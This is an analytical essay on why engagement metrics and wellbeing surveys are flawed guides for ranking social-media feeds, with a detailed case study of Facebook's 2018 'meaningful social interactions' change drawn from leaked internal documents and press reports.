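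The designer chooses the step size by testing candidates on a model of the user. The model has the right original preference but sets α at 50, when the real value is 5. After 50 items, the original preference has half the weight in the model but only about 9% for the real user. Test scores and real scores were strongly correlated (0.8) across 100,000 candidate step sizes, but the candidate with the best test score had a real score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

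The difference between the two candidates depends heavily on the scoring formula. Each round adds 1/(0.00001 + d²), where d is the distance between the item and the user's current preference. An item within 0.003 of the preference adds about 53,000 points, and an item 0.1 away adds about 100, so one very close match could account for almost all of the difference. The formula also treats users as satisfied when an item matches their shifted preference, so it wouldn't count it as a loss if someone came to want worse things. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. The example does show that a test that assumes users stay the same can go wrong when the recommender changes them, even if the test correlates well with real results.

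### People who stay longer than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user whose wishes conflict at the same moment, rather than changing over time as in the simulation. They compare the user to a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who sees the empty bowl and refills it makes things worse.

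The model divides the user into two selves. System 1 is impulsive: if an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next item without thinking about leaving. System 2 looks ahead, and it decides whether to open the app at all and whether to leave whenever system 1 isn't engaged. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The content has three properties:

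- v, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested;
- q, the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more, which they call span;
- p, the chance that an item hooks system 1, which they call moreishness.

Each item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no value and still cost W each. So, for a user who visits,

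session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

Take W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and start with no moreishness. The user wants 10 items, sees 10, and gets a net value of 5. The platform then tries two changes, each of which lengthens the session to 14 items. The first offers more that the user wants to see (q rises to about 0.93), and net value rises to 7. The second makes the content moreish (p = 0.8), and net value falls to 1. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, engagement rises steadily until sessions reach 15 items, when net value is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, and engagement collapses.

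A platform should not necessarily minimize moreishness, because gripping content may also be better content. If the average value is 1.5 + p instead of a constant 1.5, net value rises from 5 to about 9.7 as sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12. Net value then falls to zero as sessions double to about 24 items. More use therefore means more value only up to a point, and a platform can't identify that point from session lengths alone.

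Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, the engaging content is either more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second possibility involves no weakness of will. For example, people keep watching a drawn-out series of instructional videos, where one short video would do, because they haven't yet got what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement gives users nearly as much value as they could get.

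Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that users can predict how a visit will go and that using the app doesn't change them. Under those assumptions, the decision to visit is a better sign of value than the length of the visit, which supports using retention as a measure. Habit would weaken that support, but they leave it to future work.

Whether a platform gains from suggesting breaks also depends on what a model assumes about fatigue. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023), heavy use exhausts a user's interest and rest restores it, so well-timed breaks can increase long-run engagement. In the two-selves model, by contrast, breaks on a moreish feed shorten sessions and make users better off, so a company that wants long sessions has a reason to avoid them.

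### Choices that do not record how much people care

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have no inner conflict and always choose the option they value most. Engagement is still a misleading measure because it counts every choice equally.

At each visit the platform offers two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 for everybody. Niche items are worth (1 − f)/f to a small fraction f of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across users is zero. If f is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to one user in a hundred. Besbes and colleagues prove that when f is small enough, a platform maximizes engagement by always offering everyone only popular items. Users then pick something on 84% of visits. A niche item could raise that figure to nearly 100% for the few who love it, but this gain is too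 small to make up for the clicks lost from everyone else.

The alternative policy first pairs one popular item with one niche item, then returns to two popular items once the user's choices suggest no special interest. Most users need only one or two such visits, so the loss of engagement is small over a long period. If each visit counts 1% less than the one before, this policy reduces total engagement by 0.12% and increases total utility by 53.4%. If only the first visit counts, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%.

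The 53.4% is an average of very unequal gains and losses. With f at 1%, about one user in a hundred gains roughly 97 points per visit, and the other ninety-nine lose slightly because of the early niche recommendations. Anyone who doubts that one person's enjoyment can outweigh that of ninety-nine others to this extent will doubt the headline result. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in numerical tests with less extreme distributions and a platform that didn't know users' values in advance, but only when relatively few people liked niche items. The more robust finding seems to be that a platform loses little by trying unusual items if it shows several items at once and expects users to return.

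### What a platform could check

| What the measure misses | Key assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes outside the score | They compete with measured attributes for a limited budget | Track an unscored attribute, such as diversity, against a holdout |
| Very large errors | Large errors are more common than equally large differences in value | Survey users about the very highest-scoring posts |
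| Conflicting wishes | Some content keeps people on the app after they would rather leave | Ask people how long they meant to stay; randomize autoplay or breaks |
| Strength of preference | A few people value unusual items enormously | Show unusual items at random and ask how much people valued them |

Large errors are the hardest to check for, because a platform may need millions of observations to see the tail of the error distribution. A predicted probability can't exceed 1, so a feed's score may have no extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that large positive errors would then come from cases where the goal itself is extremely low. A platform should then look for the rare users who do very badly under a feed that scores well, because an average over all users would hide them.

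Conflicting wishes are easier to test for. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the time people wanted to spend with the time they did spend, and checking whether longer sessions come with fewer active users. They also suggest looking at how satisfaction varies with session length, but this can be misleading. In the moreish feed from the earlier example (p = 0.8), sessions of 10 items leave users 0.3 points worse off on average, while sessions of 30 items leave them 4.4 points better off, because very long sessions are mostly ones in which the user had a lot they wanted to see. A survey within that feed would show the longest sessions to be among the most satisfying, even though moreishness had cut the average value of a session from 5 points to 1. The loss would show up only in a comparison with a less moreish feed.

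Even a clear result might not identify the cause, because left-out attributes, power-law errors and moreish content can each make the target rise and then fall as the proxy increases. A platform would need a different remedy for each. Publishers who adapt to the ranking can produce the same curve, but none of the four models includes them. The theorems establish what follows from their assumptions, but the sizes of the effects in the examples depend on numbers chosen by the modellers or for this section's worked cases. All four models also assume that the user's utility is known, whereas a platform running these checks has to estimate it, usually from survey answers.

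## How well surveys capture wellbeing before anyone optimizes them

Survey answers are an imperfect measure of wellbeing even before a platform trains its feed to raise them, and any claim that Goodhart's law has made them less accurate has to account for that existing error.

One platform gave Cunningham and colleagues the most useful public figure, a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. If predictions and answers are jointly normal, then of two posts picked at random, the one with the higher prediction gets the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

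Some of the error may come from the answers rather than the model. Suppose only half the variation in answers reflects a stable opinion of the post, and the rest comes from passing moods and careless taps. Even a perfect prediction of the stable opinion would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with the answers, and a prediction with a correlation of 0.2 with the answers would have a correlation of 0.28 with the opinion. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for how consistently users answer, so an outsider can't tell how much of the error a better model could remove.

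### What the question asks

Small changes in wording can change survey answers substantially. Several people at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had often found large gaps between how many users say a post angers them and how many say it would anger others. Survey researchers have long asked about other people to avoid certain biases, such as reluctance to admit to a feeling. Neither form is wrong, but two companies that trained their feeds on different forms would rank posts differently, and both could truthfully claim to have asked their users.

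"Worth your time" has a different weakness in that it sets a low bar. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and in practice the question fails to separate posts that were somewhat worth the time from those that were very much worth it. A user may say yes both to a clip of a dog on a skateboard and to a friend's news that her treatment has worked. A feed trained on such answers can learn to avoid the worst posts, but it learns little about which of the others matter. YouTube tried to spread out the high answers with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". That probably helps with entertainment, but it is an odd way to rate a post about a death.

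Companies also choose survey questions for reasons other than how well they measure wellbeing. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. A question chosen for agreeing with the company's existing measures may still help detect misinformation, but that agreement is not independent evidence of what users value.

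### Who answers, and when

One advantage of surveys over engagement data is that a platform can show a survey question to a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users produces most of the likes and comments. But users choose whether to answer. *USM* (2024) describes a model for a video feed that learns from answers to questions placed between the videos. Such a model learns nothing directly from people who swipe past the question. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a news recommender with unpaid volunteer users. Its team cut each topic in the weekly survey to a single question and still got very few replies.

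A low response rate is a problem mainly when the people who stay silent differ from those who reply. Statisticians call this nonresponse bias. Suppose a platform asks 10,000 users whether their time was well spent, and 6,000 of them think it was. If 5% of the satisfied users reply and only 2% of the others do, the platform collects 300 yeses and 80 noes. It reports 79% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%. Asking ten times as many people would give 3,000 yeses and 800 noes, which is still 79%.

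The bias can also make a bad change look good. Say a new ranking irritates the dissatisfied users so much that only 1% of them reply. The platform gets 300 yeses and 40 noes, and satisfaction appears to rise to 88% although nobody is happier. Randomly assigning users to the new ranking doesn't prevent this, because the ranking changes who answers. The only sign is a fall in the response rate from 3.8% to 3.4%, which an analyst could easily overlook. Reweighting the replies to match all users by age, country and time on the app corrects the bias only as far as those characteristics explain who doesn't reply.

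Timing also matters, because a question in the feed reaches people before they know how the whole session affected them. Adding up their answers about individual items can therefore miss later regret. Someone who watches 240 clips of 15 seconds each might honestly say that every clip was worth 15 seconds, and the next morning regret the hour and the lost sleep.

Later judgments are also flawed, because people forget much of what they saw and may report the regret they think they ought to feel about screen time. Some platforms compromise with session-level surveys, which appear when a user next opens the app and ask about the previous session. One platform at the workshop recommended them as a middle ground between questions about single posts and questions about life in general. These surveys give people time to reflect, but they miss anyone who left in disgust and never came back.

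### How many answers a test needs

Asking directly about wellbeing avoids some of these problems, but only a very large test can detect the effects that ranking usually has. For two equal groups, the number of answers needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of size d four times in five.

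| Difference between groups | Answers needed per group | Invitations per group if 2% reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 78,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 2 million |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

Ranking changes usually move broad wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, so the second row is close to the best case. A shift of 0.05 SD would take a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The average would also rise by 0.05 SD if one user in twenty gained a full standard deviation and the others gained nothing, and many people would consider that a large benefit.

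With 2,000 answers per group, a platform would detect a true effect of 0.05 SD only about 35% of the time. The most likely result is therefore "no significant effect on wellbeing", whether the change slightly helps people, slightly harms them or does nothing. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Facebook document from 2020 that described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

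Asking the same people before and after the change makes the test more sensitive. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number of people needed to detect 0.05 SD falls by about half, to 3,200. Knowing whom a change affects helps even more. If an average effect of 0.02 SD comes from an effect of 0.2 SD on a tenth of users, a platform that could identify those users in advance would need only about 390 of them in each group.

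Small effects are unsurprising because wellbeing depends on so much else. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, stress income, housing and pollution, none of which a feed can change. Answers to narrower questions change more readily. When Instagram hid like counts in an internal study, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but the study found no effect on general wellbeing. The narrower result is useful, but the company would need further evidence to claim that wellbeing improved.

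### Facebook's claim about active and passive use

Wellbeing surveys are slow and noisy, so a platform may prefer to count a behaviour that researchers have already linked to wellbeing. Facebook set out a case for one such behaviour in December 2017, a month before it announced its turn to meaningful interactions. *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017), a post by two Facebook researchers, distinguished passive use, such as reading without interacting, from active use, such as exchanging comments and messages. *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (Morris, 2017) reported the researchers' view that passive use can harm people's mood and that active use, especially with close friends, can improve wellbeing.

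One randomized experiment supported them. Researchers randomly assigned some University of Michigan students to read Facebook for ten minutes and others to post there or talk to friends. By evening the readers were in a worse mood than the others, according to the passage quoted in *Is Spending Time on Social Media Bad for Us?* (McIntyre, 2017). The experiment compared two ways of using Facebook, so it can't show whether reading is worse than staying off the site.

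Most of the other evidence came from Moira Burke, a co-author of the post, and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. *Growing Closer on Facebook* (Burke and Kraut, 2014) combined the site's activity logs with repeated surveys in which 3,649 users described their relationships with 26,134 friends. People who communicated more with a friend on the site tended to report growing closer to that friend, even after accounting for their meetings, calls and emails. This finding is the most relevant to a company that wants to bring friends closer, because the researchers measured closeness itself.

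Participants in a 2016 study of wellbeing answered a survey each month for three months, and the researchers matched the answers to counts of what each person had done on Facebook in the month before. CHC's *Facebook Support Can Foster Feelings of Well-Being* (2016) reports that 60 comments a month from close friends were linked to an improvement in wellbeing as large as that seen with major life events. That is two comments a day, probably far more than a change in ranking would add.

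The same study did not support the claim about harm, since it found no effect of likes or passive reading. Facebook's *Online or offline connecting with close friends improves well-being* (2016), an earlier summary of the pair's research, reports that negative mood was about 1% higher among people who read more stories about acquaintances. Their other outcomes did not change, and the summary describes all the effects as "pretty small".

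Carnegie Mellon University claimed in its announcement that following people over time ruled out the possibility that happier people use Facebook more. Repeated surveys help account for stable differences between people, but they can't rule out events that change both Facebook activity and happiness. Someone who gets engaged will receive dozens of comments from close friends that month and will probably be happier too, but the comments may not be the reason.

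Another study from the period doesn't fit the active-passive distinction well. In *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well-Being*, Shakya and Christakis found that people who clicked more likes, followed more links or posted more status updates reported slightly worse mental health. MindBlog (2018) puts the difference at 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra activity. Posting a status update usually counts as active use, so by Facebook's account it should have been associated with better mental health.

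### Later tests of the distinction

Psychologists have since tested the distinction many times. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens, 2022) reviewed 40 survey-based studies published from 2017 to 2021 and counted how many of their results agreed with it. A result qualified if it had the predicted sign and reached a correlation of 0.10, or an effect of 0.05 in studies that followed people over time.

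| Prediction | Wellbeing (happiness, life satisfaction, positive feeling) | Ill-being (depression, negative feeling) |
|---|---|---|
| Active use helps | 22 of 56 results (39%) | 0 of 36 results |
| Passive use harms | 7 of 46 results (15%) | 15 of 34 results (44%) |

A count like this is crude, because a small study weighs as much as a large one and some studies supply several results. A meta-analysis, which pools effect sizes, suits the question better. However, Valkenburg and colleagues note that of three meta-analyses from 2019, one linked active use to higher wellbeing, while the other two found associations that contradicted this.

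A later and larger meta-analysis, *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health, wellbeing*, combines 897 effect sizes from 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most of the correlations were weaker than 0.10, whether positive or negative. Active use correlated with greater wellbeing (0.15) and more online social support (0.34), but also with more symptoms of anxiety (0.12). Across 13 outcomes, passive use had a correlation of at least 0.10 only with greater online social support (0.15).

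Averages this small could hide larger effects in opposite directions. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* compared how the same teenagers felt at different moments. Passive use was associated with better wellbeing for 46% and worse wellbeing for 10%, and for the rest the association was close to zero. In *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation*, Godard surveyed 495 young adults 21 times over a week. Active use tended to be associated with feeling more connected and passive use with feeling less connected, but these associations also differed between individuals.

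The categories may be part of the trouble. Of the 40 studies that Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed, 36 measured active or passive use in a way that no other study did. Some classed likes and comments as active, and an equal number classed them as passive. The categories also have a conceptual problem, because posting is supposed to help people by bringing them supportive replies, but reading those replies is passive use.

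*Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life* traces how researchers' categories of activity changed. Burke and her colleagues originally separated four: receiving messages and comments, sending them, broadcasting to everyone, and reading. Later researchers merged sending and broadcasting into "active use" and dropped receiving. But the 2016 result was about comments that people received from close friends, so many of the later studies did not test it. Their weak results are evidence against the broad claim that active use is good for people, but do little to weaken the narrower claim about comments from close friends.

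### What a platform can do with correlations like these

These findings would justify an experiment, but they are a much weaker basis for a ranking weight. The correlations may not be causal. In addition, a feed chooses among posts, whereas nearly all of this research compares different people, or the same person at different times. Even if people who comment more are happier, the posts that attract the most comments may not be the ones that benefit people most.

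Comments may also benefit the person who receives them rather than the person who writes them. A value function predicts whether the person looking at a post will comment on it, while the 2016 study found better wellbeing among people who received comments. That study would give a company reason to show users posts from close friends who would be glad to hear from them, but not to reward comments under a stranger's political post. The research also gives little reason to discourage reading, since many teenagers felt better when they did it.

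Even if the correlation of 0.15 between active use and wellbeing were entirely causal, a new ranking that raised active use by a tenth of a standard deviation would improve wellbeing by only 0.015 SD. A platform would need about 70,000 survey answers in each group to detect that gain. Closeness to particular friends is a more promising outcome to test, since Burke and Kraut found that it changed along with communication on the site.

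## Facebook's own evidence on its 2018 "meaningful interactions" change

In January 2018, a month after Ginsberg and Burke set out the case for active use, Facebook changed its feed to encourage more of it. In a post quoted by Fortune (2018), Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Outsiders can study the results in unusual detail because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied more than 1,300 internal documents and shared them with Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the press in 2021.

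### Why Facebook made the change

Zuckerberg's main public reason for the change was wellbeing. He cited research linking contact with other people to happiness and health, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. According to WGBH (2018), he also said that time people spent interacting in News Feed was more profitable than time they spent passively watching video.

He was less open about the state of the business. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of the leaked documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Original posts had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped it. Staff feared that people would eventually leave Facebook altogether.

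The two motives are compatible up to a point. In an internal training video, one employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the motives conflict when interactions keep people busy without doing them any good. For example, a user who writes four furious replies to a stranger gives Facebook four more comments without making anyone better off.

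Facebook's teams concluded that video and other professional content had probably contributed to the drop in metrics that prompted the change, but a data scientist admitted in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined".

### A formula in just over a month

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and had a first set of weights by 21 December. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021), a CNN report on the same documents, describes the survey the team used to choose the weights. The team asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

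The team also used experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. This was a sensible way to reverse the decline in posting, but it did not measure whether comments made the people who received them feel closer to anyone.

Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys looked limited because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that significant research had gone into MSI and that it had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before launch. It also denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

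The first version gave each interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare; RSVP to an event | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give these figures, and Metz gives the same ones, except that she puts an RSVP at 15 points. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

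In an invented example that leaves out the multipliers for now, a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and 2 significant comments, while a post insulting one side in a local dispute gets 10 likes and 20 angry significant comments.

- Baby photo: 100 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 160
- Insulting post: 10 × 1 + 20 × 30 = 610

The insulting post scores almost four times as high, although fewer than a third as many people responded to it.

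Facebook meant the multipliers to favour close relationships, and in this example they nearly do. If friends count in full and everyone who responded to the insulting post was a stranger to its author, its score falls to 183, still a little above 160. If the angry commenters belong to the same group as the author, the score is 305.

The definition of "significant" didn't exclude angry comments either. It required at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You people make me absolutely sick" would qualify for the full 30 points, while "So happy for you" would be too short to count.

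These points measured how well the feed was doing. When a feed ranks posts by expected points, a 2% chance of a significant comment is worth 0.6 points, as much as a 60% chance of a like. Even a small chance of provoking a reply could therefore decide the order of posts.

Facebook also applied the same scale in countries where people used the platform differently. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change, told Metz that people in Myanmar treated Facebook more as a news service than as a network of friends. A Facebook employee noted in 2019 that users there saw a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but it earned as many points as any other reaction.

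### Downstream MSI

Facebook also made a post more likely to appear in someone's feed if its system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Staff called these predicted interactions "downstream MSI".

The press accounts do not give the exact formula, but invented numbers show how such a term could change a ranking. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking her cousin's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on it. The photo scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.6 points. She also has a 4% chance of resharing a political post without adding text, which scores 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points, so the photo ranks first. If each reshare would bring another 50 points from people further down the chain, the political post gains 0.04 × 50 = 2 points and moves ahead of the photo with 2.2.

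The user's interest in each post is the same in both calculations, and the order changes because of what people she may never have met would do with the political post. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which many people did not much value reshares even of their own posts.

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Cunningham and colleagues report that several participants in their workshop had seen a similar negative relationship between quality and sharing at other platforms. It was especially strong for posts with long chains of reshares or high predicted downstream engagement.

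### What Facebook's experiments and surveys found

Hagey and Horwitz and Cunningham and colleagues describe several internal attempts to measure the effects of the change:

| Outcome | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Facebook | Tests in August 2018 | Daily users mostly rose, and the fall in comments slowed |
| Satisfaction with the product | Holdout, 2018 | 0.5% more people gave the highest rating |
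| General wellbeing | Survey of 100,000 people, with a six-month holdout, 2018 | No difference |
| Satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed important people | Large samples, 2019 | Not significant, or barely |
| Quality of the feed | Repeated surveys, summer 2018 | Many users thought it had got worse |

The improvement in satisfaction is tiny. If one in five users had previously given the highest rating, a 0.5% increase would mean one more user in every thousand giving it.

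The finding of no effect on wellbeing deserves more attention than most such findings because the sample was so large. If half of the 100,000 people were in the holdout, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.018 standard deviations (SD). If only one in twenty were, it had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.04 SD. The survey would therefore probably have detected a large average benefit or harm to the people who saw the new ranking.

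If the new ranking raised active use by a tenth of a standard deviation, the expected gain would be at most 0.015 SD. The survey had about a two in three chance of detecting a gain of that size if the groups were equal, and less than a one in five chance if the holdout was small. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that interaction is good for people, but it suggests that this ranking change was not a powerful way to improve the average user's life.

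The survey in which users said their feeds had got worse and the slight rise in satisfaction could both be right. A holdout doesn't measure the effect of publishers changing what they post, because people in the holdout receive the changed posts too. Suppose the new ranking raises satisfaction by 1 point, while angrier posts from publishers lower it by 3 points for everyone. Users on the new ranking end up 2 points less satisfied than before, even though the experiment correctly finds them 1 point more satisfied than the holdout.

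The published accounts do not prove that this happened. Hagey and Horwitz do not mention a comparison group for the summer surveys, and users may have been losing patience with Facebook for other reasons.

According to one internal memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the posts were also more trustworthy. But Facebook's staff concluded that the weight on comments and reshares had more than offset this benefit.

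The business results were good at first. According to a November 2019 research note that Metz describes, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue, daily users and interactions between users. The note also lists time spent on News Feed among the increases, but Hagey and Horwitz report that total time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both could be true if people spent less time in other parts of Facebook, but neither account gives enough detail to tell.

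The gains were also uneven. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer helped increase visits.

### Publishers and political parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook executive to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

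BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But when Facebook's researchers checked the complaint, they found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. A controversial subject can attract both clicks and negative comments, so the analysis does not show that the comments caused the clicks. Either way, it shows that publishers had a reason to write about controversial subjects, and its author predicted that some would do so "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

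In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that European political parties said they had already adapted to the new ranking. The social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

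The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has some reason to blame an algorithm for its attacks on opponents. An outside analysis only partly supports the team's account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, studied the public posts of Polish parties (Stars and Stripes, 2021, republishing a Washington Post report from Warsaw). After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be shared widely, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But the main opposition party, Civic Platform, had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018.

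Batorski looked only at official party pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere. Law and Justice, for instance, did not use its main page to attack what it called LGBT ideology. The unnamed party could also be a different one.

A feed can also make political debate more negative by helping angrier new parties grow, even if no party changes how it writes. Looking only at established parties may miss this effect. Poland's far-right Confederation party formed in late 2018, after Facebook's change, so it had no earlier style to change. It won 7% of the vote a year later, and Tomasz Grabarczyk, the head of its social media team, attributed about 70% of its success to Facebook. He called the ranking a "hate algorithm" and said that his party was good at emotional messages. In one week of 2020, the 14 most popular posts by Polish parties all came from Confederation, although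 Facebook objected that reactions and comments don't measure how many people saw a post.

The Spanish evidence is weaker. Constella Intelligence, a security company, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before the new ranking did, and it included one of the country's worst political crises in decades.

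### The dispute over fixes

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed several fixes. In April 2019, a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The team later focused on downstream MSI. Tests showed that reducing its role for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

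The team then wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg and summarized his answer in an April 2020 memo. She wrote that he was open to a test but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz interpret this as putting engagement ahead of safety. The quoted words are Stepanov's, and the accounts do not include the size of the MSI loss the change would have caused.

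*Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes an experiment in which a researcher turned off video autoplay, hoping that people would write more posts of their own. The researcher thought that turning it off everywhere might be good for users' wellbeing but would be difficult because of the immediate losses in MSI and long sessions. Facebook had introduced MSI to discourage passive viewing, but the metric now counted against a change that would have reduced passive viewing.

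Some of the fixes Facebook rejected would not have reduced engagement. Cameron and colleagues also report that in 2019 Facebook dropped an update favouring high-quality news because staff expected accusations of bias against conservatives. Facebook had earlier denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on any political party.

Facebook repaired parts of the formula. An angry reaction was worth five points at first, like any other reaction emoji. The company later cut it to 1.5, and then to zero around October 2020. At the same time, it planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. For the final weight of angry reactions, Facebook chose between 0 and 0.5, and according to a document Metz quotes, staff consulted the communications department about which figure would be more "externally defendable". Setting the weight to zero would not have affected the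 insulting post in the earlier example, because its points came from comments.

In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped ranking political posts higher when it predicted they would get more comments or shares. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects.

### Facebook's reply

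In its defence, Facebook told Fox Business that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, 2021). It also maintained that meaningful engagement with friends and family on the platform was better for people's wellbeing than the alternative. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook promoted anger for profit because, he said, advertisers did not want to appear beside angry posts.

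Facebook's internal researchers thought the new ranking gave publishers and parties an incentive to post angrier material. This could be true even if most political division has other causes, so the point about long-standing divisions is a fair reply only to those who blame Facebook for polarization as a whole. Backstrom came close to accepting the researchers' claim. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," he said, adding that the integrity team existed to find and limit such problems.

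Facebook also denied that it judged its teams by engagement alone. In written answers to the US Senate, it listed safety, security and the amount of objectionable content among its goals, and said it would not consider a team successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content (Facebook, 2021). That policy would rule out a new feature that increased problematic content, but Stepanov's proposal raised the question of how much MSI the company would give up to fix an existing feature.

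### How far to trust the leaked documents

Haugen had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, so she had particular reason to notice documents about harm. She also had a case to make against the company. Gizmodo reports that her lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Zuckerberg had misled investors when he announced the emphasis on meaningful interactions. Fortune (2021) reports that Facebook accused the Journal of cherry-picking from the documents.

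The public has seen even less than Haugen copied. Gizmodo and outside experts redacted the files and released them in batches (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*). *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) calls the record "fragmented" and reports that the release omits two parts of a series of notes explaining the MSI metric because they contain sensitive information.

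A selection like this can establish that something existed or happened. If a planning note lists 30 points for a significant comment, other documents are unlikely to change that. Nor are they likely to change the fact that the 100,000-person survey existed. Its result does Facebook no particular harm, and a purely hostile selection might have left it out. But the documents can't show how common anything was, because Facebook's researchers may have spoken to a dozen parties that had not changed their posts, or found several benefits in studies that Haugen never opened.

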